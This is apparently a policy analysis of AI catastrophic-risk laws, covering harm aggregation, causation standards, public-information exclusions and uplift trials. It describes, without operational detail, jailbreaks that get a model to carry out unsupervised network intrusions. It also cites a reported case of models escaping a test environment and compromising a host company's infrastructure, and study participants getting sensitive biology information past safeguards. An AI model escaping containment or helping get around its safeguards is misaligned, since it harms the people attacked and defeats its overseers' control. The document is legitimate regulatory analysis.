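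Scientific judgments in the regulations can decide whether a claim succeeds. Until 2012, for example, the regulations set the probability of causation for chronic lymphocytic leukemia at zero, so no dose could qualify a claimant for payment. The government then accepted that radiation might cause the disease, and nearly a third of these claims now succeed.

Many workers never go through the calculation. If NIOSH can't estimate the doses of a group of workers accurately enough, and the radiation may have endangered their health, the government can add them to the Special Exposure Cohort. Members who develop any of 22 listed cancers receive the payment without a calculation of the probability of causation. By the early 2020s, about 70 percent of the law's radiation cancer awards had come this way. One recent group consists of people who worked at the Savannah River weapons site in South Carolina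 between 1991 and 1993 (Hanauer, 2026, *Department of Labor's Presentation*). Under this law, including a separate part for illnesses from toxic substances, the government has paid almost $33 billion in compensation and medical bills.

### Is the test too generous?

When Congress passed the law, it found that the government had put weapons workers at risk without their knowledge or consent. Much of the uncertainty about their doses comes from poor measurement or record-keeping by the government and its contractors. A test based on the best estimate would deny some workers compensation because of those failures. Paying $150,000 to someone whose cancer had another cause costs taxpayers a modest sum, which is a less serious mistake than repeating the original wrong by refusing someone whom the work made ill.

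The earlier example, in which radiation caused 10 of 50 cancers and nobody can tell which, shows the cost of this generosity. A test based on the best estimate would pay none of the 50 workers, which is clearly too few. A test based on the upper bound could pay all of them, at a cost of $7.5 million, when paying only the ten would cost $1.5 million. A British scheme for nuclear industry workers avoids this choice by paying part of a full award when the probability that radiation caused the cancer is between 20 and 50 percent. At 20 percent it pays a quarter, so 50 such workers would receive the equivalent of 12.5 full awards.

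The American test also treats people with the same best estimate differently. A worker whose employer kept careful records may lose a claim that a colleague with patchy records would win. Research that narrows the range can also make workers lose claims, even when it doesn't show that their jobs were safer. This difference is hard to defend if the payment is meant to compensate only for cancers that radiation caused. It is easier to defend if the payment is meant to compensate workers for being put at risk and then left without good evidence, although workers without cancer receive nothing under the test.

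In the 1980s and 1990s the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins also criticized the formula, arguing that it can understate the probability that radiation caused a cancer because it counts only extra cancers. If radiation gives someone a cancer at 55 that they would otherwise have developed at 70, it caused that cancer, but the number of people who get cancer by 75 is the same with or without the exposure. Studies usually can't show how often this happens.

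NIOSH describes the upper bound as leaving 1 chance in 100 that the true probability is higher, but this holds only if the program includes all the important uncertainties and gives each a realistic range. Later studies of workers can be used to check the program's estimates. Beyea's *Implications of Recent Epidemiological Studies for Compensation of Veterans Exposed to Plutonium* compares the program's 99th-percentile risk of lung cancer with studies of plutonium workers published after 2007. The comparison also matters for military veterans, because the government uses the same program to find the lowest dose that qualifies them for cancer compensation.

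## Adding up harms across victims, time and attackers

A nuclear weapons worker with two cancers can combine the probabilities that radiation caused each one, so two claims that would fail separately can succeed together. The AI statutes allow much less combining. Their 50-person and $1 billion figures apply to harm from "a single incident", a phrase none of the four texts defines. This limit matters most for crimes that AI models could make cheaper to commit and more frequent without making any one of them very large.

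### Forty attacks

Suppose three criminal gangs use the same frontier model to attack companies between January and May. The gangs choose the targets and collect the money, while the model breaks into the networks without supervision. The 40 attacks cost $1.4 billion in stolen money and repairs. The most expensive costs $90 million, and nobody is hurt in any of them.

Gangs A and B use the same jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse. The developer learns about the jailbreak at the end of February but doesn't fix it until June. Gang C poses as a security company testing its clients' networks, so it doesn't need the jailbreak.

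| Gang | Attacks | Losses | Part of the losses at critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | $620 million | $450 million |
| B | 14 | $480 million | $300 million |
| C | 8 | $300 million | $150 million |
| Total | 40 | $1.4 billion | $900 million |

For now, this section assumes that the model materially contributed to every attack. The lack of supervision matters too, because the state laws cover a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

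### What counts as one incident

The word "single" limits the number of events but allows any number of victims. In 2017 Russian military hackers spread a destructive program called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It reached companies around the world within hours, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. If a model released something similar by itself, every victim's losses would presumably count towards the $1 billion threshold.

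The 40 attacks are much harder to describe as one incident because they have different targets and dates, and the gangs don't know each other. On the ordinary meaning of the words, they are 40 incidents, and the largest reaches only 9 percent of the threshold.

The history of SB 53 supports the same conclusion. Legislators deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July 2025 draft, so a court would probably conclude that they meant to exclude both. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not explain the deletion beyond listing "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

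Some cases would still be arguable. If Gang A robbed five banks in one weekend using one stolen password, that might be one incident or five. Insurers fought over the same question after two planes hit the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, because the leaseholder's insurance paid up to about $3.5 billion per "occurrence". The courts counted one occurrence for insurers whose contract treated a series of similar causes as one, but a jury counted two for nine insurers whose contracts lacked that definition. The AI statutes don't include such a definition.

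The wording also affects planning. A developer that foresaw all 40 attacks in January could leave them out of its published framework if it saw no material risk of a single attack causing more than $1 billion in damage.

### The same facts under other rules

Other rules for adding up harms give different results. The root-cause and one-year rules in the table below combine the cyber laws' method of adding with the AI statutes' $1 billion threshold.

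| Rule | What it adds together | Amount counted | Threshold | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single incident (the state laws and the FRONTIER Act) | One attack | $90 million | Over $1 billion | No |
| Scheme or course of conduct (SB 53 in July 2025) | One gang's attacks | $620 million | Over $1 billion | Probably not |
| Same root cause within six months | Depends on the cause | $620 million to $1.4 billion | Over $1 billion | Depends |
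| One-year total across all victims | Every attack | $1.4 billion | Over $1 billion | Yes |
| Series of cyberattacks (SB 1047) | Attacks on critical infrastructure | $450 million or $900 million | At least $500 million | Depends |

The last row comes from the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It covered a single cyberattack or a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The bill did not specify whether a series needs a single attacker. If it does, Gang A's $450 million falls short. If attacks carried out by the same model count as a series, the total is $900 million, which meets the test.

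Another item in SB 1047 would have avoided the question because it covered crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, whatever the target and however many incidents were involved. Gang A's $620 million would probably have met its threshold. The bill would also have raised its dollar figures every year with consumer prices, which its successors don't do.

New York's first RAISE text had no single-incident limit either. The definition published by the New York State Senate covered at least $1 billion of damage "caused or materially enabled by" a developer's use, storage or release of a model, so all $1.4 billion would probably have counted. The amendment that halved New York's headcount threshold also narrowed the law, because harms from separate attacks are no longer added together.

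### What the attacks have in common

The European cyber rules add incidents together if they have the same apparent root cause. This is fairly easy to apply to a broken storage component. For the misuse of an AI model, there are at least four candidates:

| Root cause | Attacks it links | Losses | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | All 40 | $1.4 billion | Yes |
| The jailbreak | All of Gang A's and Gang B's | $1.1 billion | Yes |
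| The user | Gang A's | $620 million | No |
| The developer's decision to leave the jailbreak unfixed | Gang A's and Gang B's from March on | $660 million | No |

Treating the model as the root cause makes the test almost meaningless, since it links everything anybody does with the product. Linking attacks by user makes sense to the police, but a gang can open 50 accounts under false names. Also, if 20 gangs exploited the same flaw, their attacks would be counted separately.

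A rule that links attacks to the developer's decision counts only harm the developer had a fair chance to prevent. But a developer that never looks for jailbreaks never decides to leave one unfixed, so the rule would reward developers for not looking.

The jailbreak seems the best choice, because it is a specific weakness that the developer can find and repair. But the developer would want to define each weakness narrowly, and might argue that Gang B's wording differed slightly from Gang A's. A regulator could ask whether one repair, short of withdrawing the model, would have stopped both gangs. By that test, Gang C's false identity exploited a separate weakness.

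*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking AI incidents by three kinds of root cause (technical, capability and contextual), with different time windows. Under this scheme the jailbreak would presumably be a technical cause, but the model's skill at breaking into networks would be a capability cause, so Gang C would be included again.

They tried their scheme on ten incidents, including one in which thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people without consent. At the peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 images an hour. The users were not working together, so a rule that links incidents by attacker would have left thousands of separate small cases. Under the scheme, the harm counted as severe only after those cases were grouped.

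To apply any of these rules, somebody also has to match the attacks to the losses. The developer can see what people ask its model to do but not what the victims lose, and the victims usually don't know which model the attackers used. If the gangs had split their attacks evenly between two companies' models, each developer would be linked to $700 million in losses, short of $1 billion.

### Thirty people and $600 million

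The statutes also count people and property separately. Suppose a model attacks a chemical plant, and 30 people die or suffer serious injuries while the damage comes to $600 million. The incident meets neither test. Europe's formula for adding different chemicals would express each harm as a fraction of its limit:

30 ÷ 50 + $600 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

The result is above 1, so the incident would qualify. An incident with 50 casualties and exactly $1 billion of damage has a sum of 2, yet it also meets neither test, because both require more than the stated figure.

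This formula makes each casualty equal to $20 million of property damage. US agencies use a different rate, the "value of a statistical life", when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It is based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,370 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $13.7 million. That was the Department of Transportation's figure in 2024 prices, and rising prices and wages have probably taken it above $14 million.

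The statutes' implied rate for deaths is about one and a half times the department's. That is easy to defend, since people may well care more about deaths in an attack than about the ordinary traffic risks the department deals with. The gap for injuries is much larger and harder to defend. The department values a "serious" injury, such as a crushed hand, at 10.5 percent of a death, or about $1.4 million, and the statutes' implied rate for the same injury is 14 times that.

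| Harm, in addition to $600 million of property damage | European formula | Total at the department's values |
|---|---|---|
| 30 deaths | 1.2 | $1.01 billion |
| 10 deaths and 20 serious injuries | 1.2 | $766 million |
| 30 serious injuries | 1.2 | $643 million |

The headcount test has the same weakness when no property is damaged. Either 51 deaths or 51 serious injuries are enough to meet it, although at the department's values the deaths come to $699 million and the injuries to $73 million.

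Counting deaths and serious injuries alike is crude, but it is quick and errs on the side of including an incident. If lawmakers instead counted a serious injury as a tenth of a death, a gas leak that seriously injured 400 people would count as only 40 deaths and fall below the threshold, which seems wrong for a law about catastrophes. Someone would also have to sort the injured from the dying in the first days after an attack. A better change would keep both existing tests and add the formula as a third way to qualify.

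SB 1047 addressed the gap with a clause covering "other grave harms" comparable in severity to those it listed. Gomez and colleagues found a similar gap in their severity scale. The Grok images, and a set of cases of psychological harm to chatbot users, each scored 3 out of 5 in several categories. Neither reached 4 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions, and the scale had no way to combine scores across categories.

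### The case against adding everything

Spreading the losses across the 40 attacks does not make the victims any better off, which is a good reason to add the losses up. But a rule that added up all harms would also cover nearly every popular product. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, so a car model that made up 1 percent of traffic might be involved in several hundred deaths a year without any defect.

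Cybercrime provides a similar baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the central estimate, a model would reach $1 billion in a one-year total if it materially contributed to 0.2 percent of cybercrime losses. The paper also gives the FBI's 2024 count of 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in reported losses, an average of about $19,300 per complaint. Around 52,000 complaints of that size would reach the $1 billion threshold for a "catastrophe".

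*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also shows how much the choice between a yearly total and a single incident matters. It estimates the extra harm from public access to a model that can complete a full simulated attack on a company network. To keep that harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 percent of the public level, which implies roughly $67 billion of extra harm a year without restrictions. The paper's inputs are illustrative assumptions, and it notes that SB 53's figure covers one incident, not a year. At $35 million an attack, the average in the 40-attack case, $67 billion is about 1,900 attacks a year. The model could be responsible for all of them without any one of them meeting the single-incident test.

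A developer permanently above the threshold would send officials much the same warning every year, and they would learn little from it. Staff who should be testing whether models help people make nerve agents might instead spend their time writing reports about invoice fraud.

Aggregating harms broadly causes the most problems when crossing a threshold has severe legal consequences. Under the state laws, it would mainly make a company's framework longer. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model over an imminent risk above the same figures, so broad aggregation could put almost any widely used model at risk of a ban. It makes sense to aggregate harms broadly when deciding what a company must report, but narrowly when deciding what it may release.

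### Harm without an incident

Some harm builds up continuously rather than through separate events. According to OpenAI figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed signs of a possible mental health emergency. If chatbot use led to serious injury for 1 in 9,000 of them, more than 50 people would be seriously injured. Yet there would be no incident to report, because the conversations happen all the time and each affects one person.

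Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions". They also cite Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe potential for disempowerment, meaning they might leave users with distorted beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. The proportion rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a long history of use because attention goes to vivid disasters and identifiable incidents. Finding no unacceptable answers in a sample from a chatbot does not show that the chatbot is safe to use every day for a year. The paper argues that gradual harms should not be taken less seriously just because they are harder to see, though it does not claim they are as severe as existential threats.

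It also warns against treating every change in a user as harm. Advice is supposed to change what people do, and studies of AI companions have found that people felt less lonely for a while after using them. An investigator has to name a bad outcome and examine how it relates to AI use. OpenAI's figure does not establish that relationship, since many of the 500,000 people might have been just as ill without a chatbot.

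Incident rules handle constant harm badly. Gomez and colleagues point out that if such harm triggers the rule, the rule is triggered all the time, and if it doesn't, nobody has to report the harm.

### Narrower ways to add

A law could allow some aggregation and still exclude ordinary background harm, for example by counting only harm within a time window. If losses from the gangs' attacks arrive evenly, at $280 million a month, any three months add up to $840 million and any four to $1.12 billion. A three-month window would therefore miss the attacks and a six-month one would include them. The window should move forward continuously, not restart each January. If the attacks had run from November to March, a calendar-year rule would have counted $560 million in one year and $840 million in the next.

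A minimum size per event would exclude most everyday fraud. Suppose only attacks that cost at least $10 million count, and the smaller ones among the 40 add up to $50 million. Even if Gangs A and B carried out all the smaller attacks, the attacks linked by the jailbreak would still total $1.05 billion. The nuclear accident rule uses a similar minimum, $5,000 per person, in one of its damage tests.

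But a minimum also excludes a crime that AI could make much easier. If a gang used a model to steal $1,200 from each of a million people, the total loss would be $1.2 billion, but no single theft would come close to $10 million. The law could treat the thefts as a single event, but someone would first have to establish that the same gang committed them.

Scattered harm may be better handled by a separate reporting duty that does not use the word "catastrophic". Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a normal level and issue an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. An unusual change in how often a harm happens, how bad it is or whom it affects would trigger a report. Developers would first have to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously before setting tolerances. At present each company uses its own categories and publishes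 occasional snapshots, and there are too few recorded AI incidents for reliable baselines.

Suppose a model is normally linked to $100 million of losses a month, and the law requires a report when a month's losses are 50 percent above the average of the previous twelve months. The gangs' attacks would raise losses to $380 million in January, and the developer would have to report within weeks instead of waiting for a total to reach $1 billion.

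This method can miss slow growth. If losses rose by 3 percent a month, each month would be only about 21 percent above the average of the previous twelve, so the developer would never have to report, even though losses would double every two years. Gomez and colleagues would also allow triggers for sustained increases and for crossing a fixed level. These would catch slow growth, though somebody would have to choose the level.

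## Deciding how much of a harm an AI model caused

In the last section, the AI model was assumed to have materially contributed to all 40 attacks. A real developer would dispute this. Criminals were breaking into company networks long before they had AI models, so the developer's lawyers could reasonably ask how much of the $1.4 billion the gangs would have taken anyway.

An AI model's share of a harm is sometimes easy to determine. According to Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No criminal was trying to get in, so the break-in would not have happened without the models. Most misuse is harder to analyse because a person decides to do the harm and the model only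 helps.

### The words lawmakers have tried

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, covered harms "caused or materially enabled by" a model. "Enabled" suggests help the attacker needed. A model that talks a beginner through an attack on a hospital's network enables it, while one that saves an experienced hacker a week of work arguably doesn't. The bill didn't define the phrase, so a court might have read it more broadly.

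New York's first RAISE text used the same phrase but added conditions for harm done by "an intervening human actor", as AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) records. Such harm counted only if all of the following were true:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about;
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities;
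- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm with a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

These conditions could have changed the result for the 40 attacks, because the full $1.4 billion counts under this text only if every attack meets them. If the developer had no reasonable way to stop the jailbreak before learning of it at the end of February, only the $660 million of damage that Gangs A and B did from March on counts for those two gangs. Gang C's $300 million counts too if ordinary checks on customers would have exposed its false identity, but the total is then $960 million, just below the threshold.

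The word "probable" could have excluded even more. If one user in 50 million tries to make a chemical weapon, a developer can foresee that somebody will try, but it would be odd to call an attack a probable consequence of releasing the model. Courts sometimes read such phrases loosely, as little more than "foreseeable." Still, *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, describes New York's standard as narrower than California's. Read literally, New York's standard would have left out the rare disasters the bill was written for.

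California's final law, the two that followed it and the FRONTIER Act all use "materially contribute" instead, and none of them defines the phrase. In ordinary English, a person can contribute to something that would have happened anyway, so saving the experienced hacker a week could be enough. New York's amendment therefore narrowed the law by limiting the test to a single incident, but broadened it by dropping the three conditions and making the causal link easier to satisfy.

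### Europe's lower standard of proof

The required strength of the link between the model and the harm is separate from the required certainty that the link exists. The American texts mostly cover strength, while Europe's rules also cover certainty.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship. The first report can be incomplete.

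The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats an incident as the cause of a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. This holds even when another person's decision comes between the incident and the harm. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image, and a doctor who relies on the reading harms the patient by giving the wrong treatment. But the draft excludes harm from users' misuse of a system that the provider could not reasonably foresee.

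These rules may have little effect for a while, because the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems (Mayer Brown, 2026). The draft also doesn't cover general-purpose models, which have a separate duty. That duty applies when the development or use of a model "causes a serious incident", according to the AI Act's *Recital 115*, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death, and in both cases a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough. The code's signatories report the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Their final report is due within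 60 days of resolving the incident.

This order of work suits AI incidents. On the second day after an attack on a power grid, a developer may have found only an account with suspicious conversations. New York and Illinois give developers some of the same freedom by accepting a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, but they don't specify how sure a developer must be about causation.

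### How courts decide what caused an injury

The statutes' phrases come from tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful injuries, where courts have argued over them for about a century.

Courts usually start with the **but-for test**, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The test is easy to apply when a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, because the cyclist would not have been hit if the driver had stopped.

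The but-for test fails when several causes are each enough on their own. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire from a locomotive joined another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. If each fire alone would have destroyed the property, neither was a but-for cause, and the owner would recover nothing under that test. The court held that the railroad was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. The same problem arises if an attacker asks two AI models for help and gets a full answer from each. Either developer can truthfully claim that the attack would have gone ahead without its product.

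Many American courts dealt with such cases by asking whether the conduct was a **substantial factor** in the harm. California's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. Judges usually also instruct jurors that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, but they leave that sentence out in cases like the two fires. So in California, where most of the big AI companies are based, a substantial factor normally must also be a but-for cause.

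**Material contribution** is best known from a British case, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A steelworker fell ill from breathing silica dust. Some of the dust came from a hammer that the employer had no practical way to make safer, and some came from grinders whose dust extraction it had neglected. Nobody could show that he would have stayed healthy without the grinders' dust. The House of Lords still held the employer liable because that dust had contributed materially to his illness, meaning more than minimally. He received damages for the whole illness.

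English courts later became less generous to claimants where they could divide the harm. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan* (2000), a man had breathed asbestos while working for several employers, and the Court of Appeal upheld an award of 75 percent of his damages against one of them. The steelworker in the earlier case received full damages, although the contribution was material in both cases. A "materially contribute" test therefore identifies who contributed to a harm but doesn't necessarily determine how much of the harm to count.

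*Burrage v. United States* (2014) also matters for the reporting rules. A man died after taking heroin along with other drugs, and experts thought the heroin had contributed but couldn't say that he would have lived without it. Federal law set a longer sentence for the dealer if death "results from" the drug. The Supreme Court held that those words require but-for causation, and pointed out that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead.

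The state AI laws use both kinds of wording. They use "materially contribute" to define catastrophic risk, but theft of a model's weights is reportable if it "results in" death or bodily injury. Suppose thieves use stolen weights and several ordinary hacking tools to shut down a hospital's computers, and a gravely ill patient dies that night. The stolen model probably contributed, but it may be impossible to establish whether the patient would have lived without it. On the Supreme Court's reading of "results in", the developer might not have to report the death. State courts don't have to follow that reading when they interpret state law, and it would be strange for the rule meant to catch small incidents to have the stricter test of cause.

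### Counting only the added harm

The attributable fraction is the share of a harm that would not have happened without the cause in question:

Attributable fraction = (harm with the model − baseline) ÷ harm with the model

The baseline here is the damage that the three gangs would have done between January and May by older methods. If that is $500 million, the added harm from all 40 attacks is $900 million of the $1.4 billion total, a fraction of (1.4 − 0.5) ÷ 1.4, or about 64 percent.

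Suppose a law has a $1 billion threshold and adds up the harm from all 40 attacks. If it counts all the harm once the model's contribution is material, the total is $1.4 billion and the threshold is met. If it counts only the harm the model added, the total is $900 million and the threshold is not met.

An average of 64 percent can also hide large differences between attackers. The $500 million baseline might break down like this:

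| Gang | Losses with the model | Baseline | Added harm | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, beginners | $620 million | $50 million | $570 million | 92% |
| B, some experience | $480 million | $200 million | $280 million | 58% |
| C, professionals | $300 million | $250 million | $50 million | 17% |
| Total | $1.4 billion | $500 million | $900 million | 64% |

A civil court usually asks whether something is more likely than not. A court that applied this test to each gang would count all the damage caused by Gangs A and B, because more than half of the damage each caused depended on the model, and none of the damage caused by Gang C. This gives yet another total, $1.1 billion, which is again above the threshold.

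The statutes' wording best fits the largest total, which counts all the harm the model contributed to. They define a catastrophic risk as a risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and nothing in the definition requires the developer to subtract harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose a model helps terrorists kill 60 people, and investigators think there was a 30 percent chance that the group would have carried out the same attack without it. The expected number of added deaths is 42, which is below the threshold, but the statutes would most naturally count all 60.

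The Commission's phrase "in its concrete form" leads to the same conclusion. Without the model, Gang B might have robbed other companies, in other months and for other amounts, but the bakery chain it robbed in March would not have lost its money in that way. If a court looks at each victim's loss as it happened, nearly all of the $1.4 billion depends on the model, even though the gangs would have stolen from somebody anyway. The attributable fraction instead measures how much worse off people are as a group, regardless of who the victims are. That may be what a regulator cares about.

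### Information that anyone could find

The baseline depends on what attackers could have used instead. SB 1047, the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act partly address this by excluding harm from information that people can get elsewhere, though New York's first RAISE text had no such exclusion. The exclusion's wording has also changed in substantive ways.

SB 1047 excluded harm caused by information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. The LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047* points out that people often described this as excluding anything public, but the exclusion was narrower. A method published only in a specialist journal is public, but an ordinary person would probably never find or understand it, so a developer whose model explained it could still have been responsible.

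SB 53's test no longer refers to an ordinary person. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the test is now whether the public can already get the information "in a substantially similar form" from somewhere "other than a foundation model". New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use the same words. A journal article containing the information therefore seems to help the developer, at least if the model only repeats its contents.

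The scope of the exclusion then depends on how courts read "substantially similar form". It covers much of what a model can tell anyone if they compare facts, but little more than copied text if they compare the help a person receives. A model that answers a beginner's questions one at a time, and works out why their last attempt failed, gives them help that no library contains, even if every fact in its answers is in a book. Comparing the help fits better with the rest of the definition, which is about "expert-level assistance" with weapons and not about facts.

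The exclusion also applies only to information. When a model breaks into a network by itself, it is acting rather than providing information, so the developer can't rely on hacking manuals being on sale.

The closing words, "a source other than a foundation model", deal with the problem of the two fires. Suppose the gangs would have done $500 million of damage without any foundation models, but $1.3 billion without this particular model, because they would have switched to a rival's. Compared with that second figure, this model added only $100 million, or 7 percent. The rival's developer could make the same argument about its own model. Together the two models added $900 million of harm, yet each developer could show that it was responsible for only about $100 million. The clause leaves other foundation models out of the comparison, which stops developers from using each other as an excuse,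 but it does so only for information.

The FRONTIER Act partly undoes this. The U.S. House text keeps the state laws' exclusion unchanged, but its item on weapons covers only "assistance that is not publicly available", without specifying the source. If a rival has put an equally capable model online, a developer could argue that the help is already publicly available, and the rival could argue the same. The sponsors may not have intended this. Adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to the item would fix it.

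Information can also lose its protection over time. If someone gets dangerous instructions out of a model and posts them on a website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so the next model that repeats the instructions would fall within the exclusion.

### When a rival already offers the same thing

Several developers' own policies treat rivals in the opposite way. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

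Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in 2025, had a similar clause in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another company passed a dangerous capability threshold without adequate safeguards, because its own model would then add little risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* built the comparison into its thresholds, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model that only matched what was already available would not meet them.

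The companies have a reasonable argument. If a capable model with no safeguards is free to download, a second company that refuses the same requests inconveniences its honest customers, such as vaccine researchers, and barely slows down a terrorist. But the argument depends on judging the rival's model correctly, and the people judging it work for a company that gains if they find it just as dangerous. A terrorist may also not know about the rival's model, or may lack the equipment or skill to run it. And if every company reasons this way, safeguards across the industry could fall to the level of the least careful company, which is presumably why OpenAI promises to stay above that level.

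State law doesn't forbid any of this, because it lets the developer choose its safeguards and requires it to follow its own framework, which can allow exceptions. But the developer must still treat the danger as a catastrophic risk even if a rival's chatbot would give the same answers. It has to assess the risk and publish a summary, and a statement that the model poses no catastrophic risk could be false.

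### Trials with beginners

A baseline for weapons is hard to find in crime statistics because attacks are so rare. Researchers have instead run experiments in which some people work on a task with an AI model and others work without one. The results have varied widely.

Anthropic ran one such trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. People without relevant expertise had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. The control group, which had only the internet, averaged 25 percent, and the group that also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Each group had only about ten people.

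Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems that people can do at a computer. Those with AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval, 2.6 to 6.9). The researchers could compare the beginners with experts who had only the internet on four of the sets, and the beginners with AI did better on three of them. About 90 percent of the beginners with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards.

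In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 beginners to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. The tasks together resembled a procedure from virus research. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group completed the core sequence, or roughly four people and five. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

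It is tempting to turn these ratios into attributable fractions. If help makes success R times as likely, the formula becomes:

Attributable fraction = 1 − 1 ÷ R

For the laboratory trial, a ratio of 1.4 gives 29 percent, with a plausible range of −35 to 62 percent. For the computer tasks, a ratio of 4.2 would give 76 percent. But accuracy on a set of problems doesn't measure the chance that an attack succeeds, and neither does a score for a written plan. A plan that scores 63 percent may be no more workable than one that scores 25 percent if both leave out the same vital step. The laboratory trial comes closest to measuring that chance, but its result is the least certain.

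Even a perfect trial with volunteers would measure only part of the baseline, because the number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try, which such a trial can't show. Suppose that without AI ten groups a decade would attempt an attack, each with a 1 percent chance of success, which gives 0.1 expected successes. If AI raises the chance to 1.4 percent and also makes an attempt look feasible to 30 groups, the expected number is 0.42. The attributable fraction is then 76 percent, but an estimate based on the trial alone would be 29 percent.

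The trials also differ from real attacks in their conditions. Volunteers work under supervision for a few days or weeks, with equipment provided and no need to avoid the police. A committed group might spend two years on an attack and might include somebody with training. The models in these trials also date from 2025, and later ones are much more capable, so a trial that found little help is weak evidence about a model released since.

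The computer-based study makes it hard for a developer to argue that its model gives beginners nothing beyond what a search engine would, and the laboratory study makes it hard to argue that a good score on biology questions translates directly into laboratory skill. The trials' control groups also roughly match the baseline in the statutes, which is what people could learn without a foundation model. Such control groups are getting harder to arrange as search engines put AI-written answers at the top of their results.

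Similar trials for cyberattacks seem to be scarcer. They may also matter less to the statutes, because the item on cyberattacks covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. For those attacks, the relevant question is what the people who set the model running would have done without it, not how much a beginner improves with its help.

### Should a number decide?

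Courts already use numerical thresholds to decide causation in some cases. In the *Daubert* litigation over whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, a federal appeals court in 1995 required evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk. A doubled risk corresponds to an attributable fraction of 50 percent, the same threshold at which the American government compensates nuclear weapons workers with cancer. An AI law could likewise treat a model as a cause only if the attributable fraction is at least 50 percent, or some lower figure.

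The main attraction of a numerical test is that "material" would no longer be a matter of opinion. Honest lawyers can disagree about whether saving a hacker a week is material, and a company that gets it wrong may face a penalty. The test would also keep a developer from being linked to every crime in which its model gave trivial help, such as tidying up an email. It would match the advice of the experts Newsom commissioned, who wanted lawmakers to focus on the danger AI adds. And it would give developers a reason to run more trials like those above, since a company with evidence would be in a stronger position than one without.

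But an AI law has no baseline as reliable as the cancer statistics behind the radiation test, and as AI spreads there will be fewer attacks carried out without it to count. The developer also holds most of the evidence, in its logs and test results, so it could strongly influence the estimate. For a report due in 72 hours, there would be no time to produce an estimate.

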